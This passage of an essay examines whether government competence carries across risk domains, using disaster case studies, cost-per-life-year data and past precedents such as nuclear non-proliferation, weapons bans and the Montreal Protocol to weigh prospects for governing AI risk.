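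Ledesma and colleagues (2023) then reached a more favourable verdict on the index in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which include undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths. They also compared each country's toll with the toll expected for its age structure. Countries with higher preparedness scores had lower mortality on this measure, even after adjustment for income.

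But the result depended on which estimates of excess deaths they used. It held with those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, but disappeared with those from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*. Many poor countries don't register all deaths, so every worldwide estimate relies partly on a statistical model. The index may have had some predictive value, but too little to show up with every model's estimates.

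The index measured preparedness for pandemics only months before one arrived, yet it predicted results poorly or only modestly. It covered laboratories, plans and laws, but not whether leaders would use them, whether the public would cooperate, or how early the virus would reach a crowded city. Anyone predicting results in a different domain faces the same gaps, as well as the differences between the domains.

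### How both findings can be true

A strong general factor between countries is compatible with wide variation within them, because averaging over many functions cancels out much of what is peculiar to each one. If ρ is roughly 0.45 and we know a country's scores in 12 domains, their average would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the country's general level, so we would know that level very well.

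The same average would have a correlation of only about 0.64 with the country's score in a thirteenth domain, so it would explain about 41% of the variation there. Hanson and Sigman and Gingerich could therefore both be right, the former that one score summarises states well and the latter that it is a poor guide to a particular agency.

ρ also depends on which countries are compared. A worldwide sample includes both Denmark and Somalia, and most of the general factor's predictive power comes from differences that large. Suppose we compare only rich, stable countries, whose general levels of competence have half the standard deviation of the world's, while agencies within each country vary as much as they do elsewhere. The variance of the general level then falls to a quarter of its worldwide value, and ρ falls from 0.45 to about 0.17.

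In that narrower group, failure in one domain predicts much less about performance in another. If about one government in six can solve a problem, a government that scores one standard deviation below average in another domain has about a 5% chance of solving it at a ρ of 0.45. At a ρ of 0.17, with scores measured against the narrower group, the chance is about 12%, compared with 16% before the failure is taken into account. The assumption about how similar rich countries are is only a guess, but any reasonable figure would lower ρ.

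The United States, Britain and the other rich countries with important AI companies are all in this narrower group. Their general competence makes total collapse unlikely, but it barely helps predict which of them will handle AI well.

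## Has one government handled a hard risk well while failing at an easier one?

Ratings and surveys can show that competence varies within a government, but only particular cases can show a reversal, in which a government handles a harder problem well and fails at an easier one. Four pairs of cases look promising, from the United States in 2020, Japan in 2011, the Netherlands since the 1950s and Bangladesh since the 1970s. In each, one government took on both tasks in roughly the same period.

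Under the strict test, a pair of problems counts as a reversal only if the one the government handled well was harder on at least one of the five sources of difficulty and easier on none. Few pairs of real problems meet this test.

### A vaccine that worked and a test that didn't

China published the genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. The CDC traditionally develops the first American test for a new disease and sends it to public health laboratories around the country. This time the job went to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000.

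*CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) is an audit by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the CDC's parent department. The lead scientist at one CDC laboratory working on the test asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. A second CDC laboratory was short of space, so it made the test's chemicals and a synthetic piece of the virus at the same time. It would normally have kept the two jobs apart, because a trace of the synthetic material in the chemicals can make a clean sample look infected. Staff used about four versions of the quality-control procedures, and the CDC shipped the kits before it finished checking them.

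The CDC's test kits went to 110 laboratories within four weeks of the genome's publication. Within days, some laboratories reported that they couldn't get the test to work, so they couldn't yet use it on patients. The CDC delivered a working version by 28 February. Its own investigation, published in December 2021 as *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, found two faults. Synthetic virus had contaminated one component, and another was badly designed, so parts of it stuck together and gave a positive signal when no virus was present. According to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies came at a cost*, no other authorised test was available for weeks.

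On 15 May 2020, the same department and the Department of Defense announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020). The programme backed six candidates based on different technologies, so that it didn't depend on any one of them. Companies began large-scale production while trials were still running, and in some cases the government agreed to bear the loss if a vaccine failed. Army engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and officials gave 18 supply contracts legal priority over other orders.

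GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020, each about 95% effective in trials, and that US vaccinations began on 14 December. The two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of the year.

The vaccine was clearly the harder task. It cost far more and needed six companies and two departments to work together. It offered fewer chances to correct mistakes, because a large trial takes months, while a laboratory can recheck a test kit in days. Neither task had powerful opponents. Complacency doesn't explain the faulty kits. The danger was less certain in January than in May, but CDC staff told the auditors that their leaders talked daily about a "National emergency".

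The CDC's best defence is that it had much less time. It had no samples of the virus, yet it produced a working test within two months of the genome's publication. European laboratories had contamination problems too. *Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination* describes how commercial batches of test chemicals contaminated with synthetic virus delayed testing in several countries. But Europe did not depend so heavily on one product, and 38 of its laboratories in 24 countries could already test for the virus by 29 January, before the CDC had shipped its faulty kits.

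Operation Warp Speed was also less successful than it first appears. Companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, well short of the target of 300 million. Pfizer, which made one of the two vaccines with the German company BioNTech, paid for its own research and received American money as an advance order. Even so, the government took a large risk on a difficult project and mostly succeeded, a few months after it had failed to staff a small laboratory properly.

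This reversal is well supported, but it occurred within a single risk domain, so it doesn't show that a government that is bad at handling pandemics can be good at something else. It does show that the American response to COVID-19 included both very good and very bad performances, which makes the pandemic a less clear example of government failure than Nate Soares suggests.

### Buildings that stood and a power plant that flooded

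A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011. Less than nine seconds after the first instrument detected it, the Japan Meteorological Agency sent an automatic warning to televisions, radios and phones. People on the nearest coast had about 15 seconds before the strong shaking began. Tokyo got no warning, according to USGS's *March 11, 2011 M9.0 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake Early Warning Times*. The Japanese agency underestimated how hard the city would shake. The system also struggled with the aftershocks. By the end of March it had given proper warning of 15 of the 22 strongest, while 11 of its 45 warnings preceded almost no shaking.

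Japan's buildings did better in the 2011 earthquake. Narafu and Ishiwatari, in *Building Performance*, a World Bank note, estimate that the shaking killed fewer than 200 of the 19,845 people who were dead or missing by that September. Japan had introduced the first national earthquake design code in 1924, after fires following an earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in and around Tokyo. Since then, officials and academics have surveyed the damage after every major earthquake and revised the code.

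The most important revision came in 1981. The old code required a building to withstand a sideways force of 20% of its weight without structural damage. The new one raised the force to 100% but allowed damage as long as it didn't endanger lives. Of the buildings that collapsed in the Kobe earthquake of 1995, 97% were older than the 1981 code. The government then began subsidising the reinforcement of old buildings, and the region's railway company strengthened more than 17,000 bridge piers under its bullet train lines.

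Some of the success was luck, because the ground shook quickly back and forth in 2011, which damages most buildings less than slower shaking does. The estimate of deaths is also uncertain. *Prevention of Hypothermia in the Aftermath of Natural Disasters* gives a ratio of nine tsunami deaths to one earthquake death, which would imply about 1,600 deaths from the earthquake itself. But Nishiyama, Okawa and other government researchers inspected the area and also found almost no severe damage from shaking in buildings that met the 1981 code (*Building damage by the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku earthquake*).

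The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Its safety regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The plant's defences were designed for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that one could reach more than 15 metres, but the company ordered further study instead of improving the defences. It gave the regulator that figure only four days before the disaster. The tsunami was about 14 metres high. It flooded the backup generators, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

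In 2012, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. In *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), the nuclear policy researchers James Acton and Mark Hibbs listed fairly simple measures that could have prevented the accident, such as moving the emergency generators uphill or putting them in watertight rooms.

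Protecting one plant's generators is a smaller job than making a whole country's buildings safe. After decades of effort, about 10.5 million Japanese houses still needed reinforcement in 2008. But nuclear regulation was harder in other ways. A large company and its ministry had reasons to resist costly changes, the last comparable tsunami on that coast had struck more than a thousand years earlier, and nuclear accidents are too rare to give regulators much practice.

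The contrast may also be between earthquakes and tsunamis rather than between building officials and nuclear officials. More than 90% of those who died in the disaster drowned. *Earthquake Early Warning and Tsunami Warning of JMA* (Hoshiba and Ozaki, 2012) reports that the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first tsunami warning about three minutes after the earthquake. That warning predicted waves of only 3 metres for Fukushima, and the agency later upgraded it. Japan underestimated the tsunami in many places, including at the nuclear plant.

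However, the Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicentre than TEPCO's plant and survived a wave of similar height, because another company had built it on higher ground. So it was possible to protect a Japanese plant from a rare tsunami. This reflects badly on TEPCO, but it also complicates the comparison, because both companies had the same regulator and the plants differed mainly because of the companies' own decisions.

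### Dutch dikes and Dutch gas

Without dikes and dunes, 60% of the Netherlands would flood regularly, according to *Towards Improved Flood Defences*, and nine million people live in that area. In 1953, a storm broke through the dikes in the south-west, killed 1,836 people and destroyed property worth about a tenth of the country's annual output. The government appointed a commission, which proposed legal limits on the chance of flooding. The strictest, for the most crowded parts of the west, allowed a flood once in 10,000 years on average. No Dutch flood since 1953 has killed nearly as many people.

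A national agency and 21 regional water authorities, some of them centuries old, look after the main defences. They now have to meet stricter standards, under which the yearly risk of drowning in a flood should be at most one in 100,000 for everyone behind the defences by 2050. The Delta Programme (2024), the government's long-term plan for water, reported that 80% of people had this protection in 2020 but expected the share to reach only 82% by 2029.

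Natural gas extraction created a different hazard for the Dutch state to manage. Companies began extracting gas from the huge Groningen field in the north in 1963, and as the gas came out, the ground settled and caused earthquakes. These were small by Japanese standards but shallow, and the local brick houses weren't built to withstand them. In August 2012, a magnitude 3.6 earthquake near the village of Huizinge damaged thousands of homes. The following January, the mining inspectorate recommended winding down extraction, but the government ignored the warning, and production that year was the highest in decades.

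DutchNews.nl's *Damning report slams state, oil companies for Groningen gas failures* (2023) reports that the field had earned the state more than €360 billion by 2023, while Shell and ExxonMobil shared about €66 billion. That February, a parliamentary inquiry published its findings as *Groningers before Gas*. Its main conclusion, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry*, was that the interests of local people "have been structurally ignored", with disastrous consequences. Gas Outlook reported soon afterwards that about 13,000 homes still did not meet safety standards. The government stopped regular extraction in October 2023, ten years after the inspectorate's advice, and parliament made the closure permanent in 2024.

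The gas earthquakes were probably the harder problem by any measure that includes cost and opposition, although flood protection was the harder engineering task. Engineers had to hold back a sea and three large rivers, whereas a few companies and ministers only had to cut gas production. But cutting it would have cost the treasury billions of euros a year, left homes and factories short of fuel, and brought the government into conflict with two of the world's largest oil companies. The dikes are expensive too, but hardly anyone in the Netherlands loses income when floods are prevented.

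The success with floods is also less certain than seventy quiet years suggest. If a dike designed to fail once in 10,000 years were ten times more likely to fail, it would still have had a 93% chance of lasting from 1953 until today. Inspections give better evidence, and most of the main flood defences do not yet meet the current standards, according to the Delta Programme, although those standards are stricter than the old ones. In September 2026, the official in charge of the programme said that spending must at least double to keep the sea out and fresh water in, and that even this would not prevent all the damage from climate change (DutchNews.nl, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, 2026).

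The gas case still shows that a country's general reputation can mislead forecasters. The Netherlands is known for careful engineering and patient public administration, and its mining inspectorate gave good advice soon after the Huizinge earthquake. A forecaster who relied on that reputation would have wrongly expected the government to follow the advice.

### Cyclones and factories in Bangladesh

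Bangladesh's low, crowded coast is one of the worst places in the world for a cyclone to land. In *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (2012), the public health researcher Ubydul Haque and colleagues put cyclone deaths at 500,000 in 1970, about 140,000 in 1991 and 4,234 in 2007. They attribute the decline to early warnings, shelters, evacuation plans, coastal embankments and better public awareness. The government runs the warning programme with the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society, and tens of thousands of volunteers go from house to house with megaphones and flags. Cyclone Amphan, another powerful storm, killed a few dozen people in the country in 2020.

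Using the 1970 figure as a baseline overstates the achievement of Bangladesh's government, because Bangladesh was then still the eastern half of Pakistan. Anger at the distant Pakistani government's slow response to the cyclone helped the independence movement. The storms also differed in strength and in where they landed. A fairer comparison is between the 1991 and 2007 storms, when deaths fell by a factor of about 33, too large a drop for luck alone to explain. However, foreign donors paid for many of the shelters.

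On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. Large cracks had appeared the day before. A bank on a lower floor kept its staff away, but factory managers ordered their workers back inside. The owner had meant the building for shops and offices, but he had added floors without proper permission, and heavy generators shook the structure. Bangladesh had a national building code, but no agency had the staff to enforce it. Another garment factory had collapsed in the same district in 2005, killing 64 people.

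This failure looks easier to prevent than cyclone deaths because someone only had to keep people out of a building that was visibly breaking. Making thousands of factories safe was much harder because it threatened business and political interests that cyclone protection did not. Clothing brought in about four-fifths of the country's export earnings, many factory owners sat in parliament, and foreign brands could move their orders elsewhere if prices rose.

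Most of the improvement afterwards came from outside the government. Within weeks of the collapse, trade unions and mainly European clothing brands signed a legally binding agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Its engineers inspected about 1,600 factories, and brands had to stop buying from those that refused to make repairs. By 2019, the factories had fixed about nine-tenths of the hazards found in the first inspections. The government hired more inspectors and ran a separate programme for factories that the brands didn't cover, but repairs there were much slower.

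The difference between the programmes suggests that the factories could have been safe earlier if someone with enough power had insisted. But the improvement was narrow. In July 2021, a fire in a juice and snack factory outside Dhaka killed more than 50 workers, many of them trapped behind a locked door. The garment brands' inspectors had never had a reason to visit, because the factory didn't make clothes.

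### What a year of life costs

Economists have a broader way to compare domains than studying a handful of disasters. They divide the net cost of a safety measure by the years of life it saves. If a government spent money only to prolong lives and had perfect judgment, the last dollar it spent in each domain would buy about the same amount of life. If one agency paid $20,000 for a year of life while another paid $2 million, moving money from the second to the first would save more years of life.

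In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures, from vaccinations and seat belts to limits on industrial chemicals. Where they could, they adjusted the published figures to a common method and to 1993 dollars. The median measure cost $42,000 per year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures against injuries, and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances.

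The medians for federal regulators differed just as widely.

| Agency | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | $23,000 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | $68,000 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $78,000 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | $88,000 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $7,600,000 |

The environmental median is about 330 times the aviation median. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that the US government doesn't respond to risks in proportion to the harm they do. Tengs and John Graham (1996) later estimated that a better choice of measures could save about 60,000 more lives a year for the same total cost.

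The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling has criticized tables of this kind. Her *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998) examined an earlier, widely quoted list of expensive regulations and found that the government had never adopted some of the most expensive ones. In 2002, she and the economist Frank Ackerman raised a similar objection to the estimate of 60,000 lives. Most of the environmental measures behind it had never taken effect, so cutting them would free little money for anything else.

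The table's medians therefore describe the measures that economists had analysed, which aren't necessarily the ones the government paid for. If an agency studies a rule that would cost $1 billion per year of life saved and then rejects it, the agency has shown good judgment, but the estimate still raises its median.

Heinzerling also criticised discounting, which treats a future year of life as worth less than one today. Toxic substances often cause cancer decades after exposure. At the 5% rate that Tengs and colleagues used, a year of life saved 30 years from now counts as less than a quarter of a year today, which makes a measure look more than four times as expensive. That distortion is large, but far smaller than 330 times. Environmental rules also prevent illness and protect wildlife, and a figure based only on deaths leaves out these benefits.

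After these corrections, the gap would probably be much smaller, though some of it would remain. It would still not be a reversal, because the figures show what each measure costs, not how hard it was to adopt. But they do make it hard to believe that one consistent standard guides all American safety policy. The differences may reflect what voters want, since many people fear an involuntary dose of poison more than an equal risk on the road.

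### One hundred risks chosen at random

Whether Europe or the United States seems more cautious about new risks depends on the examples chosen. People who consider Europeans more cautious often cite genetically modified food and hormones in beef, which Europe restricted more tightly. But American rules were stricter on fine particles in the air and on blood donors who might carry mad cow disease.

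James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks that people had discussed and drew 100 at random. For each risk and each year from 1970 to 2004, they judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules.

They found no significant difference on average over the whole period. Europe became modestly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990. The pattern varied widely from risk to risk, and the most common trend was no change. In a later book, *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), Wiener and his co-editors concluded that both sides apply precaution selectively to particular risks rather than following a general national style.

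The study measures how strict governments chose to make their rules, not how competent they were. Europe also isn't a single government, and in the 1970s individual countries made most of these decisions. But the result is close to what domain-specific competence would predict, because knowing only whether a rule is European or American gives very little indication of how strict it is. The risks were picked at random, so a few memorable examples can't explain the finding.

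### How many of the pairs survive?

The ratings below compare the risks in each pair on the five sources of difficulty. They are rough judgments, and other people might reasonably change several of them.

| Source of difficulty | United States: vaccines or tests | Japan: buildings or the nuclear plant | Netherlands: floods or gas earthquakes | Bangladesh: cyclones or factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
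| Cost of acting | Vaccines harder | Buildings harder | Gas harder | Cyclones harder |
| Opposing interests | About equal | Plant harder | Gas harder | Factories harder |
| Number of actors | Vaccines harder | Buildings harder | Floods harder | Cyclones harder |
| Clarity of the danger | About equal | Plant harder | Gas harder | Factories harder |
| Chances to learn | Vaccines harder | Plant harder | Floods harder | About equal |

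Only the American pair passes the strict test, but both of its tasks belong to the same risk domain. So none of the four pairs is a clear case of a government handling a hard risk well in one domain while failing at an easier one in another.

The Japanese and Bangladeshi pairs might qualify if the failure is defined as one missed precaution, such as moving generators out of reach of water or keeping workers out of a cracked building. Both dangers were known beforehand, so this judgment doesn't rest only on hindsight. But this definition compares a single precaution with the decades of work behind the success, and almost any failure looks easy to avoid once someone has identified the step that would have prevented it. The Dutch pair doesn't qualify even under this definition, because the missed precaution would have meant giving up a large part of the state's income.

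Of the four pairs, one is a solid reversal, two are doubtful, and one probably isn't a reversal. This evidence refutes only the strictest theory of general competence, which makes no allowance for luck. Kokotajlo's weaker claim, that a government can do well at one thing and badly at another, clearly holds because every pair includes a real success and a real failure.

The pairs can't show how common such contrasts are, because they were chosen for their contrast. Someone could just as easily collect governments that handled two risks equally well or equally badly. If 190 governments each faced 20 risks, there would be 36,100 pairs to choose from. Even at the 0.6% rate of reversals in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, more than 200 of those pairs would be reversals.

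To estimate how often reversals happen, researchers would have to draw their cases at random, as Hammitt and Wiener did.

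## Which past successes come closest to the problem AI poses?

Daniel Kokotajlo wanted examples that resembled the risk from AGI and had gone well, but most famous successes meet one of these criteria much better than the other. A past danger resembles AI if people badly want the technology behind it, rival powers have to cooperate to control it, informed people disagree about how dangerous it is, and governments have to act before a disaster settles the dispute.

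Readers of Soares's post suggested several candidates: nuclear non-proliferation, the bans on chemical and biological weapons, the Montreal Protocol on CFCs, the Y2K repairs and asteroid tracking.

### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five

At a news conference on 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He then said that as many as 25 countries might have the weapons during the 1970s, according to *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012). By 1975 there were about seven, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has any. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the total to nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

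Kennedy attached a condition to his forecast, "unless we are successful" (Time, *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*), so the low number doesn't prove him wrong. But *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) surveyed predictions made by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War, and found that most had been too pessimistic. They either underestimated what governments could do to stop the bomb from spreading or overestimated how many countries wanted it.

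There is evidence for both explanations. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* mentions dozens of nuclear weapons programmes that states cancelled voluntarily. Sweden dropped its programme mostly for its own reasons, but South Korea and Taiwan stopped theirs in the 1970s under heavy American pressure. CSIS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* credits the United States and its partners with three kinds of barrier: treaties, American promises to defend allies (which reduced their need for a bomb of their own), and penalties such as sanctions for countries caught trying to build one.

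The main treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), looked weak when it opened for signature in 1968. It was set to last only 25 years. As Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts, it lacked effective verification, and France and China, which already had the bomb, declined to join. So did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, some of which had active weapons programmes. The treaty became much stronger later. France and China joined in 1992, members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and inspectors gained wider powers after they discovered how much of Iraq's weapons programme they had missed. A critic in 1970 could have described the treaty's weaknesses accurately and still misjudged how it would turn out. But most of these improvements took more than twenty years, and governments may not have that long to deal with AI.

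Nuclear non-proliferation resembles the problem AI poses in that states had strong reasons to want the technology, and the superpowers cooperated to limit its spread while preparing to fight each other. It is much less similar in two other respects. The danger of nuclear weapons was obvious after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though people argued about whether more nuclear states would make war more likely. And as Yudkowsky stressed, nuclear weapons didn't make their owners richer the way AI does.

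The superpowers were also asking other countries to go without nuclear weapons while keeping their own. The world's stock of warheads kept rising until about 1986, when it reached roughly 70,000, and it is still around 12,000. An AI policy modelled on this would have the United States and China stop everyone else from building the most advanced systems while they raced each other. That might help against misuse by small states or terrorists, but it would do little about the danger described by Soares, who thinks the first sufficiently powerful system could be fatal whoever builds it.

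Mau, who defended the nuclear example in the comments on *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, guessed that a dramatic warning shot would give the United States and China strong incentives to discourage risky AI. Those incentives would resemble the interest the United States and the Soviet Union shared in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading. They wouldn't necessarily lead the United States or China to restrain itself.

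Restraint between the great powers is now weak. New START, which had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) noted in *(Just Like) New START is Over* that, for the first time in decades, no agreement between the two countries limits these weapons. They also mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, that Washington preferred to seek a better deal including China, and that no talks were taking place.

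In May 2026, diplomats from 130 states met for the NPT's periodic review conference, which ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international inspection. The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

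The deadlocks at review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may be less serious than they look. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, and that members still expressed general support for the treaty. The attacks on Iran seem more worrying than the failure to agree on a document, because other countries may conclude that accepting inspections doesn't protect them.

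In November, Trump, Xi and Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three leaders set no date for the dialogue and made no commitment to cut their arsenals. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

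### Two weapons bans, one with inspectors

Poison gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War. In 1925, governments agreed in Geneva not to use it, but they could still make and store it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, required members to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors. It now has 193 members. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of all the stocks that members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished destroying its stocks in July 2023, eleven years after its final treaty deadline.

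The Chemical Weapons Convention is one of very few agreements that have persuaded rival powers to give up a whole class of weapons under foreign inspection. But its inspectors could count only what governments declared or what they found themselves. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine in several attacks after the country joined.

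LawrenceC argued that the major powers gave up little by banning gas. It hadn't broken the deadlock in the trenches, even when used on a massive scale, and was mainly useful for terrorising weaker opponents. Once the major powers had lost interest in it, they could enforce the ban on smaller countries with some success. Syria's government fits this account well, because it was fighting rebels who couldn't retaliate with gas. The convention is therefore a poor precedent for getting states to give up something valuable, though it is a good one for verification. It also came decades after the disaster that made people hate gas.

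The Biological Weapons Convention followed almost the opposite course. Governments signed it in 1972, when the only large germ attacks in a modern war had been Japan's attacks on China. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so the United States had little left to give up. The convention took effect in 1975 and now has nearly 190 members, but it has never had inspectors.

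The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the convention and secretly broke it from the start. In the early 1970s it began building Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the truth in 1992, after a defector described the programme to Britain. Governments then spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

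The Biological Weapons Convention helped make germ weapons shameful, and no state is known to have used them on a large scale since 1945. But the largest germ weapons programme in history grew while the treaty was in force, and it was properly exposed only after nearly two decades, with a defector's help. The contrast with chemical weapons suggests that a ban on dangerous AI would need some way to inspect other countries' facilities.

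### The chemicals that companies learned to replace

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In May 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

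Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. The strongest evidence that CFCs were responsible arrived over the following months, and manufacturers had spent more than a decade calling the theory that CFCs destroy ozone unproven. The hole was a warning, but there had been no wave of skin cancers. The protocol therefore comes close to what an AI treaty would require, which is for many countries to take costly action based on a disputed forecast.

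The ban on CFCs became possible because industry changed its mind. According to *What does it take to ban a thing?*, American business opposed any ban until 1986, when DuPont, the largest producer, had developed alternatives. The American government then led the campaign for one. European governments resisted until their own producers, such as ICI, had substitutes too. It also helped that eighteen companies, mostly in the United States, Britain, France and Japan, made most of the world's CFCs in the early 1980s.

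It is partly true that governments banned CFCs only once the chemicals had become easy to give up, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. But the prospect of regulation helped to create the substitutes that made stricter rules possible. In 1986, DuPont was saying that it could have substitutes on the market in about five years if regulation made the investment worthwhile. Few customers would pay more for a new chemical while the old one stayed legal and cheap.

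Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol several times, and richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones comply. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. In their 2022 assessment, UN scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

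In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the finding became public. Air samples collected thousands of miles away had exposed the violation without any help from the factories. Nothing comparable had revealed the Soviet germ laboratories. Secret AI training would leave no trace in the air either, although large data centres use a lot of electricity.

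### Dangers that nobody wanted to keep

Y2K was a fault in software. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Businesses and governments spent years finding and fixing the faulty code. Common estimates put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. The United States accounted for about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent less than a tenth on its own systems.

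The start of 2000 brought few serious computer failures, and people still argue about whether the repairs were necessary. Sceptics point to Italy and Russia, which started late, spent far less and had little trouble. Defenders reply that such countries relied less on old computers and benefited from fixes international software companies had already made. A few failures show the date fault was real. American intelligence lost the use of some satellite data for several days, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

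The Y2K repairs to power, banking and telephone systems were probably worth the money, though many businesses could probably have waited for minor programs to fail and then fixed them. Like AI, Y2K concerned software, and people acted on experts' warnings before any disaster. But nobody gained from leaving the fault in place. A bank that ignored it would have lost its own records, so regulators mostly had to inform and coordinate people who already had good reasons to act. By contrast, a company that cuts corners on AI safety may profit from doing so while exposing everyone to the danger.

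There is even less conflict over asteroids. In 1998, NASA adopted a goal from Congress of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, and it met that goal about two years late. In 2005, Congress asked it to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020, but it has still found fewer than half. A space telescope due to launch in 2027 should speed up the search. In September 2022, NASA also crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes.

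Asteroid defense is a proportionate response to a rare danger, and governments began it before an asteroid had hit a city. But it has very little value as a precedent for AI, because nobody makes money from asteroids, one country can do most of the work, and astronomers can settle most disagreements with a few more nights of observation.

### Are things easy to ban when nobody wants them?

The saying that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them" entered the debate through Kaj Sotala's recollection of Anders Sandberg's research. Sandberg gives a more careful version in *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter published in 2024. He writes that bans can work when "nobody or only a few want the technology", but he also lists two other conditions. One is that the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or that its use is obvious. The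 other is that there is a single point of decision and enforcement.

He adds that bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to get it are strong, or when many parties are involved. He doesn't say how many of the conditions a ban needs, so the list works better as a checklist than as a rule.

Human cloning fits the saying best. Most countries condemned or banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg thinks the restriction succeeded because very few people wanted to clone anyone. Nuclear weapons fit it worst, because several countries badly wanted them and the restrictions have still held fairly well. Sandberg attributes this to political pressure more than to law, and to the difficulty of making a bomb, which let governments control materials and key components.

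By 1972 the United States and Britain had little use for biological weapons, so governments found it easy to sign a convention banning them. The ban failed because one signatory still wanted the weapons and nobody could check whether it was complying. Low demand makes a ban easier to pass, but one determined country can defeat it if there are no inspections.

Another problem with the saying is that it treats demand as fixed, when several of the successes came from reducing it. American security guarantees gave allies less reason to build nuclear weapons, and substitutes reduced demand for CFCs. Demand, like difficulty, has to be judged by what people could have known before the ban, and at that point DuPont's customers certainly wanted CFCs.

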